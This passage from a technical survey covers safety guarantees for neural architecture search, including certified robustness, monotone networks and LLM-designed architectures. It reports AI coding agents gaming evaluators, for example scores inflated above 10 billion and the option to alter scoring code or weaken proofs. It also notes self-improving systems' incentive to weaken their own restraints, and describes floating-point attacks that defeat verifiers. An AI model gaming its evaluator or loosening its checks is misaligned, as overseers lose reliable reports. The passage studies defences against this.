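To build the new part, the algorithm measures how far an unfinished chain is from the target. Suppose the target is depth 4 and mixing "several" along the width. An empty chain is four steps short in depth and one short in mixing, a distance of 5. Adding a 3×3 convolution reduces the distance to 3, and a ReLU, a linear layer and another ReLU bring it to 0. Some operation always reduces the distance by at least a fixed amount, so the algorithm never has to backtrack. Many of the 1,402 available operations have identical properties, so αNAS needs to compare only 87 at each step. Four steps therefore take 348 comparisons, while there are about 57 million possible sequences of four of these operations.

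Jin and colleagues prove that this procedure returns a part with the required properties whenever one exists. Their program adds random choices for variety and stops if it runs too long, so it can miss a solution, but anything it returns still has the properties. The program took 67 seconds on average, compared with 1,932 seconds for trying sequences in random order.

Jin and colleagues started from ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, and found a network with the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96% fewer parameters. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they cut the computation of the larger ResNet-50 by 23% at equal accuracy. They also claim in the abstract a 7% reduction on EfficientNet "without any degradation in accuracy", but after full training that smaller network scored 74.3%, against 75.2% for the original. When they replaced parts at random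 and ignored the properties, the search made almost no progress, which is good evidence that the properties help it find accurate networks.

Shape, depth and mixing don't make a network safe. The braking networks with margins $-d+v+15.1$ and $-d+v+14.9$ can share one architecture, and therefore all three properties, yet only the first satisfies the braking formula. Swapping the last layer's weights for "brake" and "hold" would reverse all the advice without changing any of the properties. Jin and colleagues remark that network design has no "strict correctness requirement", and αNAS often relaxes the properties during its search.

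### Architectures large enough for the task

In *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) calculate a network size for which some choice of weights is certain to meet a given control specification, such as keeping a vehicle within a safe set of states.

Their result relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. Ferlez and Shoukry assume that some controller with a known Lipschitz constant $K_{\text{cont}}$ already meets the specification with a safety margin $\delta$. Nobody needs to know what that controller is. The network only has to be large enough to imitate any controller of this kind closely:

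$$K_u\,\mu\,\tau\,e^{(K_x+2K_uK_{\text{cont}})\tau} < \delta, \qquad \eta \le \frac{\mu}{3K_{\text{cont}}}, \qquad N \ge n!\left\lceil \frac{E}{\eta}+2\right\rceil^n.$$

- $\mu$ is the largest permitted difference between the network's output and the controller's.
- $K_x$ and $K_u$ limit how strongly the machine's motion depends on its state and on the control signal, and $\tau$ is the time between checks. The first inequality keeps the accumulated deviation below $\delta$.
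- $\eta$ is the spacing of a grid laid over the states. There are $n$ state variables, and $E$ is the widest range of any of them.
- $N$ is the number of linear pieces that the network must be able to represent.

The proof interpolates between the controller's values at the grid points. With two state variables, each grid square splits into two triangles, and the values at a triangle's corners determine one linear function on that triangle. A network that takes minimums and then maximums of $N$ linear functions can represent any continuous surface made of $N$ linear pieces.

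If all three constants are 1, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1 and the range is 60, the formula gives about 120,000 pieces. The braking network with one layer of 64 units has at most 2,081 pieces. With six state variables and the same settings, the formula gives more than $10^{17}$. The calculated size is sufficient but may be far larger than necessary, so a search can't use it to exclude smaller networks.

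The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights. Even the smallest braking architecture can satisfy the braking formula, but training only reduces the error on a finite set of examples and may still end at $-d+v+14.9$. A larger architecture contains more good weight settings and more bad ones. Ferlez and Shoukry do show that a failed training run isn't due to the network's size, but the trained network must still be verified.

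### Monotone networks

Some safety requirements restrict the direction in which the output can change. For example, a shorter distance $d$ or a higher closing speed $v$ should never turn "brake" into "hold". A network can guarantee this if it receives $-d$ and $v$ as inputs, has no negative weights and uses activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025), a paper on modelling materials, explains why. Raising an input can't lower any weighted sum in the first layer, so it can't lower that layer's outputs after activation, and the same holds for each later layer.

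For the braking formula, this removes the need for a verifier. If the margin never falls as $-d$ or $v$ rises, its lowest value in the specified region must be at the corner $d=20$, $v=5$. One evaluation there settles the formula for a network of any depth. A designer can go further and build the result into every candidate. If $m$ is any monotone network, define the margin as

$$g(d,v) = m(-d,\,v) - m(-20,\,5) + 0.1.$$

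Within the region, the first term is at least as large as the second, so the margin is at least 0.1 whatever the weights are. The search can then optimize for accuracy, but it must still reject a network that advises braking everywhere.

The simplest monotone networks can't represent every reasonable braking policy. With non-negative weights and ReLUs, the margin is convex, so its value halfway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. Suppose the network should advise "hold" at 10 metres with a closing speed of 1 metre per second, and at 30 metres with a closing speed of 13 metres per second. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared could stop in time from either. If the margin is negative at both points, it is also negative halfway between them, at 20 metres and 7 metres per second. But the specification requires "brake" there, so a network that meets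 it must brake needlessly in at least one of the two cases.

Other designs avoid this restriction. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) combines several monotone branches by taking their minimum, which keeps the result monotone without making it convex. The margin $\min(20.1-d,\ v-4.9)$ has this form. It is negative in both "hold" cases and at least 0.1 throughout the specified region. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a 2023 method by Runje and Shankaranarayana that uses special activation functions instead. The method also lets the designer choose, for each input, whether the output should rise with it, fall with it or be free to do either.

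Training can also be harder, since non-negative weights conflict with the assumptions behind common methods of choosing starting weights, according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025). A training penalty for violating monotonicity is easier to add, but it only discourages violations. Companies do use built-in constraints. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) mentions production ranking systems and a patent on monotone networks for credit risk. Such applications have inputs that should move the output in a known direction, such as the number of missed payments. The brightness of one pixel has no such direction, so monotonicity helps little with networks that read camera images.

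### Layers with bounded sensitivity

Knowing a network's Lipschitz constant gives a limit on how much a small input change can affect its scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to turn this limit into a certificate for each prediction.

Suppose the constant is 1 and the top two class scores differ by 0.3. If the input moves by a distance $r$, the list of scores moves by at most $r$. The shortest way to close the gap is to lower the top score by 0.15 and raise the other by 0.15, which is a movement of

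$$\sqrt{0.15^2+0.15^2} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.21.$$

For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, the certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by $L\sqrt2$. No input change smaller than this radius can alter the predicted class. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase the radius, because it would also multiply $L$ by ten.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.21 allows one value to change by about 54 of the usual 255 steps if the others stay fixed, or all of them to change by just under one step each.

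According to *LiST* (2026), calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. Designers therefore multiply the layers' constants to get an upper bound. ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any input. In an ordinary network the product is usually too large for the certificates to be useful, so the design has to keep every layer's constant at 1.

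One way is to divide each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor. But if a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, the division reduces the second factor to 0.25, and ten such layers would almost erase that part of the signal. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. In two dimensions, a rotation by any angle $a$ does this:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \cos a & \sin a \\ -\sin a & \cos a\end{pmatrix}.$$

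Training can adjust $a$ freely, and the layer's constant is 1 for every value. Brau and colleagues describe similar constructions for larger matrices and for convolutions.

This helps a search because one run of the network on an image gives both its answer and the certified radius. Scoring 200 candidates on 100 images each takes 20,000 runs and no verifier, whereas verification in the earlier example could take up to 69 days. The guarantee also restricts the search space, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The DASH search, which chooses among types of attention, could not simply adopt this guarantee.

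The certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a braking network wrongly advises "hold" at 10 metres and 15 metres per second with a lead of 0.3, it gives the same wrong advice everywhere within 0.21 of that point. To prove the braking formula, the carmaker could divide the region into 67 by 84 cells and check the centre of each. Every point in a cell is within 0.211 of its centre, so if "brake" leads by at least 0.3 at all 5,628 centres, it leads everywhere in the region. This works well with two inputs, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

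### The loss of accuracy

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best recent results for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The last two columns give certified accuracy for input changes up to the stated radius.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Certified, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | not reported |
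| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for the smaller radius | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for the larger radius | 41.0% | not reported | 22.4% |

EfficientNet-B0, the much smaller network from which one αNAS search started, reached 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet without any certificate. The constraint therefore still lowers accuracy by about 18 percentage points on a difficult task, even with two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10 the drop is closer to 5 points, since the best networks found by DARTS-type searches exceed 97%.

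The gap is closing slowly. Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 from 14.2% to 22.4%. At radius 0.14 they claim a 3-point improvement over earlier work, but that is among networks trained without generated images. An earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained with generated images, had already reached 40.7%, only half a point below theirs.

Architecture has a modest effect within this family. With one billion parameters and 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 was 28.6% with 8 layers, 30.0% with 32 and 28.9% with 128. A search over depth and width could find such gains, but they are small compared with the accuracy lost by imposing the constraint.

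Part of that drop in accuracy depends on how large a radius the designer asks for, as the two ImageNet rows show. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the same trade-off in networks that label every pixel of an image, where a setting in the training loss controls the balance. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For a braking network with two inputs, the drop would probably be much smaller than on photographs, because a good braking rule changes gradually with distance and speed.

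### Output layers that force a safe action

The most direct construction leaves the network alone and corrects its output. For the braking formula, the last step replaces the "brake" score $s_b$ by

$$s_b' = \begin{cases} \max(s_b,\ s_h+0.1) & \text{if } 0\le d\le 20 \text{ and } 5\le v\le 30,\\ s_b & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s_h$ is the "hold" score. Inside the region, "brake" now leads by at least 0.1, so the formula holds for all 200 candidates and any weights. Accuracy can't fall if "brake" is the correct answer throughout the region, because the layer changes nothing outside it. The search should attach this layer before it scores a candidate, or it may reject a good network for mistakes that the layer would correct.

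For this specification, a forced output is better than a Lipschitz constraint and doesn't assume monotonicity. But the guarantee comes entirely from a two-line rule rather than the network, and the carmaker must still trust several other things.

The measurements have to be right. If the sensor reads 2 metres too long, an obstacle at 19 metres appears at 21, and the rule doesn't apply. Extending the rule to 22 metres solves this if the error never exceeds 2 metres. It doesn't help when the detector misses the obstacle.

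The rule must also be the last step before the brakes, and "brake" must actually slow the car. In the controllers that Prebet and colleagues examined, it didn't always do so. If the search can rewrite the whole program, as some systems based on language models can, the rule must be in code that the search can't change.

Even a perfectly enforced rule may be inadequate, because a fast car needs far more than 20 metres to stop. The designer could replace the fixed distance with the stopping distance, which is $v^2/10$ if the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. But if the sensor sees only 60 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time from a closing speed above $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$ metres per second under any rule. It would need a longer-range sensor or a lower speed limit.

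Forced actions can also conflict. A second rule might forbid hard braking when a truck is close behind. If both rules apply at once, no action is allowed, so the designer has to prove that every situation leaves at least one allowed action or decide which rule takes priority.

A network can be built to force an output when it is uncertain, as well as on particular inputs. GloRo, a training method described by Brau and colleagues, adds an "abstain" answer, which the network gives whenever the top class's lead is too small for the required radius. A braking system could treat "abstain" as "brake". With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a required radius of 0.21, it would accept "hold" only when "hold" leads by about 0.3. Measurement errors smaller than the radius could not have caused that "hold", though it could still be wrong.

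All these constructions require a property that can be written as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. "Brake when the distance is at most 20 metres" can be written this way, but "Brake when the camera image shows a pedestrian" cannot, because applying the rule would first require recognising the pedestrian. In practice another neural network does that, and the guarantee does not cover its errors.

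## What can be guaranteed when language models design the architectures?

When a language model designs a network, a verifier can still prove properties of the trained network, and calibration data can still be used to bound its average error. Guarantees about the search for a design are much weaker. Some assume most of the improvement they are meant to prove, and others limit only the risk of accepting a change that doesn't help.

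### When candidates are programs

In the searches described so far, someone fixed the search space in advance. A language model can instead write each candidate as a program, so the space includes every program that runs. Nobody can draw uniformly from such a space. Fifty-nine independent draws from the model still have a 95% chance of including one from the top 5% of the programs it tends to write, but not of all programs in the space. A test that corrects for every candidate the search could have returned has no fixed number of candidates to use in the correction. Learn-then-test still works if the engineer fixes a list of trained networks before looking at the calibration data.

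Programs can also exploit mistakes in the evaluator. A DARTS cell can only transform its input, but a program may be able to read files or change the scoring code. In the braking search, a program that looked up the validation answers would score 100% but be useless on the road. A more capable designer is more likely to find such a mistake.

### ASI-ARCH

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that searches for new forms of linear attention. Language models carry out every step of the search. One proposes an architecture and writes its code, another trains it and repairs errors, and a third analyses the result for later rounds. The proposals draw on summaries of about 100 research papers and on earlier experiments.

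The search ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. These produced 1,350 candidates that beat DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design, and passed the filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and count 105 as state of the art at that size. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

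The main danger was leakage, where an architecture lets the model see later tokens. Because a language model learns by predicting the next token, it could then copy the answer. ASI-ARCH checks the code for this before training and discards any candidate whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. At 340 million parameters, it also changes the later tokens of a text and checks that the model's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same. This is a good test, but it could miss a leak that occurs only on unusual inputs. The 10% rule is cruder, since it would accept a leak that lowers the loss by 8% and reject a real breakthrough that lowers it by 12%.

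A third of each candidate's score comes from a language model that rates qualities such as elegance and novelty. The other two thirds measure improvements in loss and benchmark accuracy, but the formula gives diminishing credit for large improvements. After about 900 experiments, the language model's ratings therefore had more influence on which candidates ranked highest. Even a proof that this search converges would partly concern those ratings.

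On average, the five large models beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the benchmarks that guided the search and by 0.29 points on six new ones. The drop may reflect selection bias, or the new benchmarks may suit DeltaNet better, since Mamba2, which human researchers designed, also went from 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet to 0.13 behind. A gain of 0.29 points is small in any case. On one of the six new benchmarks, scores move in steps of 0.83 points, which suggests that it has 120 questions. Two more correct answers there would raise a model's average over the six by 0.28 points.

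The five models also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet, so a comparison at equal training time would be less favourable to them.

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of state-of-the-art architectures grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. But any search with a constant chance of beating a fixed baseline would produce linear growth, even if its later architectures were no better than its earlier ones. The falling loss of the 50 best candidates is better evidence that the search was still improving.

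### The autoresearch loop

Autoresearch, a prototype by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is much simpler. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model edits one training file, runs it for five minutes on one GPU and reads the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise restores the old file. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of held-out text. At 12 runs an hour, it can run about 100 experiments overnight.

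Jain and colleagues build a version of this loop in which the data and the evaluation code are off limits to the agent. This rules out the simplest ways to cheat. But the loop keeps the best of many noisy scores, so it is still subject to selection bias and will probably keep some useless edits.

Jain and colleagues claim to prove that their version converges to the best achievable score. Their theorem assumes that experiments are independent draws and that each has at least some fixed chance of improving on the best score so far. Neither assumption holds for the loop, because each edit starts from the current best file, which makes the draws dependent, and the chance of improvement is zero once the search reaches the best achievable score. Their proof shows only that the best recorded score converges to some value, which is true of any search that keeps its best result. They also report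 fine-tuning a commercial model whose weights are not public, so their experiments are weak evidence.

### AgentNAS: a conventional search in a space written by a model

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, use the language model to write the search space and then hand the search to a conventional algorithm. Their system, AgentNAS, has three phases:

1. The language model proposes up to 160 architectures and settles on the best, called the seed.
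2. It turns the seed into a template with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each.
3. An evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of these modules.

The template allows at most $8^{20}$ combinations, about $10^{18}$, which is close to the size of the DARTS space. The search can also choose among five learning rates. Because the space is finite and known before the third phase starts, the earlier results on random search apply to it. An engineer can also add a fixed output layer outside the slots, such as the one that forces "brake", so that every combination satisfies the braking formula. But any claim of near-optimality covers only the space that the language model wrote, and a better architecture may lie outside it.

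AgentNAS beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. The seed alone beat them on 10, so most of those wins didn't depend on the evolutionary search. The search still helped on most tasks, and on images projected onto a sphere it cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7%. On two tasks, the best new combination was worse than the seed. The main results come from a single run per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

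A language model may also have read about a benchmark during training, and held-out data cannot correct for this. Jeong and colleagues therefore withheld the name and description of the data on seven tasks. The model could inspect the examples but recognised the subject of only one task, which involved chess positions. AgentNAS had the lowest average error on these tasks too, so its results are unlikely to depend on remembered solutions.

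### A convergence theory and its assumptions

Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search*, analyse a loop in which the language model itself learns from the search. In each cycle, the model writes $N$ candidates, and each gets a proxy score, its accuracy after one pass through the training data. Candidates that score above a threshold and differ enough from earlier ones join a collection $S$, which also contains architectures by human designers. Fine-tuning then makes the collection more probable under the model:

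$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_\theta\; -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S}\ln p_\theta(a).$$

Here $p_\theta(a)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes architecture $a$. The theory has six results:

- This fine-tuning step is an update of the cross-entropy method, which the GA-NAS proof also uses.
- The mean score $Q_t$ of the model's candidates in cycle $t$ never falls by more than a sampling error: $Q_{t+1}\ge Q_t-\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$.
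- The share $C_t$ of candidates above the threshold settles at some level. Under an extra assumption, that level is 100%, and $C_t \ge 1-(1-C_0)^t$.
- A model that writes only the changes to an existing program produces valid code more often than one that writes the whole program.
- Rejecting near-duplicates stops the model from writing a single architecture every time.
- A formula predicts how well the proxy score ranks fully trained networks.

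The result about the mean score assumes most of what it concludes. The selected candidates obviously score at least as well on average as the full batch. It is harder to show that a model fine-tuned on them also writes better candidates, since it might combine their features into programs that work badly. Adhikari and colleagues assume that the update never lowers the mean score in this way. They admit that nobody can currently verify this for LoRA, the fine-tuning method they use, which trains a small set of added weights. The proof about $C_t$ needs the same assumption, although the theorem doesn't list it.

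Reaching the 100% level requires a model that can put all its probability on good architectures. The written assumption is too weak for the proof because it requires only that every good architecture have some positive probability. Adhikari and colleagues say that LoRA generally violates even the written assumption. The abstract nevertheless gives the formula for $C_t$ without this condition.

The collection also doesn't match the theory, which assumes a sample of the model's current good candidates. The collection accumulates candidates from all cycles, leaves out near-duplicates and includes the human designs, so even an unlimited number of candidates per cycle would not give it the distribution that the proof requires.

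The guarantee against repetition is extremely weak. It ensures that no architecture has a probability above $1-\delta$, where $\delta = e^{-K|S|}$ and $K$ measures how poorly the model fits the collection. If $K$ is 1 and the collection has 100 members, $\delta$ is about $4\times10^{-44}$, so the model could write the same architecture practically every time without violating the theorem.

### The theory's predictions and the data

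Adhikari and colleagues compare the theory with an earlier experiment in which three language models wrote 3,300 architectures over 22 cycles. The mean score rose from about 0.62 to 0.68, as predicted. But with N = 50 candidates per model in each cycle, $1/\sqrt N$ is about 0.14, so a fall larger than the observed rise would also have been consistent with the theorem.

The share of good candidates levelled off at 73% to 76%. If half the candidates had been good at the start, the formula for $C_t$ would give at least 97% after five cycles. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the lower level to LoRA, which is possible, but they did not test this by varying how many weights LoRA trains.

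To estimate how often the code is valid, they assume that each token is correct with probability 0.995, and that a full program has 200 tokens while a list of changes has 40. The list of changes should then be valid $0.995^{-160}\approx 2.23$ times as often as the full program. The observed ratio was 1.41, even though they chose 0.995 after seeing the data.

The formula for the proxy score starts from a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. This is the variance of the fully trained accuracies divided by the variance of the differences between full and proxy accuracy. The predicted rank correlation is

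$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+1/\mathrm{SNR}}}\right).$$

To test it, Adhikari and colleagues fully trained 12 to 16 of the best architectures from each language model.

| Language model | SNR | Predicted rank correlation | Measured rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.330 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The formula's values are far too low in all three cases. Adhikari and colleagues stress that the order of the models matches the theory, but Qwen and DeepSeek have the same SNR, so the theory predicts only that Mistral should come first. Mistral would come first by chance one time in three.

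The formula can fail even when a proxy ranks networks perfectly. Suppose three networks have proxy accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% and reach 90%, 92% and 94% after full training. The order is the same, but the formula treats the differences of 50, 32 and 14 points as noise, which gives an SNR of 0.012 and a predicted correlation of only 0.11. It assumes that the differences are random, whereas networks with low proxy accuracy often have the most left to gain. A low SNR is therefore not enough reason to distrust a proxy score, contrary to the paper's advice.

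The high correlation for Mistral is also weaker evidence for the proxy than it seems, because its architectures were trained on different datasets, mainly handwritten digits and photographs of faces. If one dataset is easier, networks trained on it will score higher both early and late in training. This would produce a correlation even if the proxy can't rank two architectures for the same task.

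### The Gödel machine and its statistical version

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, changes its own program only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof must show the change to be better than continuing with the current program, including its search for proofs. This guarantee is much stronger than any convergence theorem for architecture search, but it is very hard to obtain for a system that learns. To prove that a third hidden layer would improve the braking network, the machine would need a mathematical model of what training will produce and of the encounters the car will have.

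The Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test on fresh data. It freezes the current version and the proposed one, sets an error level for the test, and then compares the two on newly drawn examples. It adopts the new version only if the test passes. If attempt $k$ has error level $\alpha_k$, the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most the sum of all the levels. One possible schedule is

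$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)} = 0.05\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

Neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, so the total never exceeds 5%, however long the system runs. Failed attempts also use up part of this budget. The table shows how quickly the levels fall. Its last column gives the number of paired comparisons that, by Hoeffding's inequality, are enough for a 90% chance of confirming a true gain of one percentage point.

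| Attempt | Error level | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 236,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 368,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 503,000 |

The hundredth test is 5,000 times as strict as the first but needs only about twice as much data, because the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the strictness. Shrinking gains are a bigger problem. Improvements usually get smaller as a system matures, and detecting a gain of half a point takes four times as many comparisons as detecting a gain of one point.

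If the amount of data per attempt can't grow, the tests soon miss most improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated how often tests would detect a fairly large gain with at most 512 observations. The best possible test would detect it 62% of the time on the first attempt, 15% on the tenth and 4% on the fortieth. Their own test would detect it 24%, 5% and 1% of the time.

Their simulations suggest that fresh data matter more than the shrinking budget. In one task, a system that relied on a quick screening of eight examples adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine adopted none in 2,000 runs, but used about nine times the resources. A simpler rule that tested every change at the 5% level also adopted none, used fewer resources than the Statistical Gödel Machine and ended with slightly better results. In another set of simulations, the shrinking budget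 cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected a larger number of useful changes. The simpler rule is probably better for a short project in which a useless change does no harm.

In a short experiment with a real network, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and let the system propose lower learning rates for further training. The first proposal produced a network that was right on 3,941 comparisons where the old version was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old version was right, so the system adopted it. The second looked 0.43 points better on development data, but the counts on fresh draws were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The experiment shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts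 are too few to show how often it errs over a long run. The revised paper no longer counts several results from older experiments as certified, because the reported bounds didn't support them.

The guarantee covers only the measured quantity, so each braking network the system adopts would still need its own proof of the braking formula.

### Limits on what a self-improving system can learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a system that changes its own architecture can still learn reliably from limited data. Their answer depends on the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree 9 in one variable, classified by their sign, have a VC dimension of 10, so whatever labels ten different points have, even random labels, some polynomial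 fits them.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that modifies itself can learn with a guarantee for every possible data distribution if and only if the union of all classifiers it could ever reach through its own changes has a finite VC dimension. A system that keeps raising the polynomial degree without a limit loses this guarantee, even if every increase improves the fit.

Limiting the VC dimension of each architecture separately does not necessarily limit the VC dimension of their union. A family with a single classifier has VC dimension zero, but the union of infinitely many such families can have infinite VC dimension. This matters for searches over programs, where every trained candidate is a single classifier.

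Their remedy is to accept a change only if it improves validation accuracy by a set margin and the new architecture belongs to a family whose VC dimension was limited in advance. The same validation data can then be reused for any number of changes, because the error bound covers the whole family. If every change must lower the true error by at least 0.5 percentage points, a system that starts at 6% error can make at most ten changes when the best member of its family has 1% error.

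In practice, the required margin is very large. It grows with $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $K$ is the limit on the VC dimension and $n$ is the number of validation examples. If $K$ were only 12,802, the number of weights in the largest braking network, an error bound of one percentage point would require about 128 million examples, with the constant set to 1. The rule is unusable for models with millions of parameters. The theorem does not imply that a self-improving system will fail, since a guarantee for every possible distribution is a very demanding standard. A team can still test one frozen network on fresh data, whatever the VC dimension of its family.

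The rule also works only if the system can't change it. Wang and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for improvement may have an incentive to weaken the conditions that restrain it. They suggest enforcing the rule from outside the system or requiring that changes to the rule also satisfy it, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

### How evaluators are gamed

Designers game an evaluator when their programs raise the score without solving the task. Such a program may contain the expected answers, exploit a special case that the scoring code handles wrongly, or alter the scoring code.

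*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) measured this on a geometry problem, in which a program must place 26 circles in a square of side 1 without overlap to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known sums are about 2.636. Without safeguards, the recorded scores of programs written by the stronger of two language models rose above 10 billion.

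These scores were easy to recognise as false. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so the squares of the radii add up to at most $1/\pi$, and the sum of the radii is at most $\sqrt{26/\pi}\approx 2.88$. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 in the runs without a reviewer. Architecture search rarely has such a limit, so an accuracy of 99.5% may be false or real.

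In other runs, a second language model read each program and rejected those that seemed to exploit the scoring. This reviewer rejected 7.8% and 16.6% of the stronger model's programs in two settings, and none of the weaker model's. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that review becomes more necessary as models improve. This is plausible, but they tested only one task, with two runs per setting, and don't report how often the reviewer was wrong. The reviewer was the weaker model, so it may have missed subtler exploits in the stronger model's programs. When the stronger model wrote the programs, the best valid score was no higher with the reviewer than with the simple cut-off at 3.

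A reviewing model is useful when nothing better is available, but its judgement is not a guarantee. A frozen evaluator outside the designer's reach is a stronger defence because it blocks changes to the scoring code even if nobody notices the attempt. Any mistakes already in the evaluator remain.

### When every result comes with a proof

*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by accepting only results with a proof. Its language models write quantum programs that are too large to simulate, so the programs mostly could not be tested on examples. Researchers first write a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Like the braking formula, the specification has a precondition and a postcondition. The models must then supply the program, a limit on the resources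 it uses, and proofs that it meets the specification and stays within the limit.

The models can edit files freely, so they could make the task easier by weakening the theorem or adding an axiom. A separate verifier therefore checks that each submission leaves the theorem statements and definitions in the frozen specification unchanged and that its proof uses only permitted axioms. This is much more reliable than asking a reviewer whether a program looks legitimate.

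The models reduced the computation needed for one standard function, arcsine, by a factor of 290 compared with the best published method. In a simulation relevant to nuclear fusion, the factor was nearly 12. Each proof covers all the inputs in its specification, and a search through thousands of failed programs does not weaken it. Shirobokov and colleagues still have to check that the specification describes the right problem. The proofs guarantee that the programs are correct, but not that they use close to the least computation possible.

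The carmaker can use the same arrangement for the braking formula. A language model may propose any architecture, as long as a verifier it cannot control checks the final weights against a frozen formula. Some designs will be much harder to check than others. The best ASI-ARCH architectures rely on gates that multiply values computed from the input, and these products loosen a verifier's bounds.

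## Does a proof about the network hold for the software that runs?

A proof about the network may not hold for the software, because most proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round the result of almost every operation. In an ordinarily trained network, the rounding errors are usually far too small to change the answer. But they can change it if the network contains very large constants, if engineers reduce its precision after the proof, or if someone built the network to mislead a verifier.

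### Rounding and the order of operations

Many networks run in single precision, a format that stores each number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, and

$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1.$$

The order of operations matters for a network because every unit sums a list of products. That order depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

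For the braking network with the margin $-d+v+15.1$, each rounding error is about a millionth, while the lowest margin in the specified region is 0.1. Rounding can't plausibly break the braking formula there. But another network could compute the same function as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-d+100{,}000{,}000)-100{,}000{,}000+15.1.$$

At the corner $d=20$, $v=5$, the input to the ReLU is 99,999,985, which single precision rounds to 99,999,984. The margin becomes −0.9 instead of 0.1, so the program outputs "hold" where a correct proof about the exact network guarantees "brake".

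### The 2020 demonstration

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors could defeat a real verifier. They trained attack-resistant networks on handwritten digits and small photographs and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the network's answer. Then they searched near the most dangerous permitted change for tiny variations where rounding did alter the answer. The variations they found showed that the proofs were false for several ways of running the same network on CPUs and GPUs.

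The attacker in this experiment controlled only the images. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the architecture and weights, they misled CROWN, an incomplete verifier, as well. Since they picked images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, their results are weak evidence of how often rounding would affect an ordinary image.

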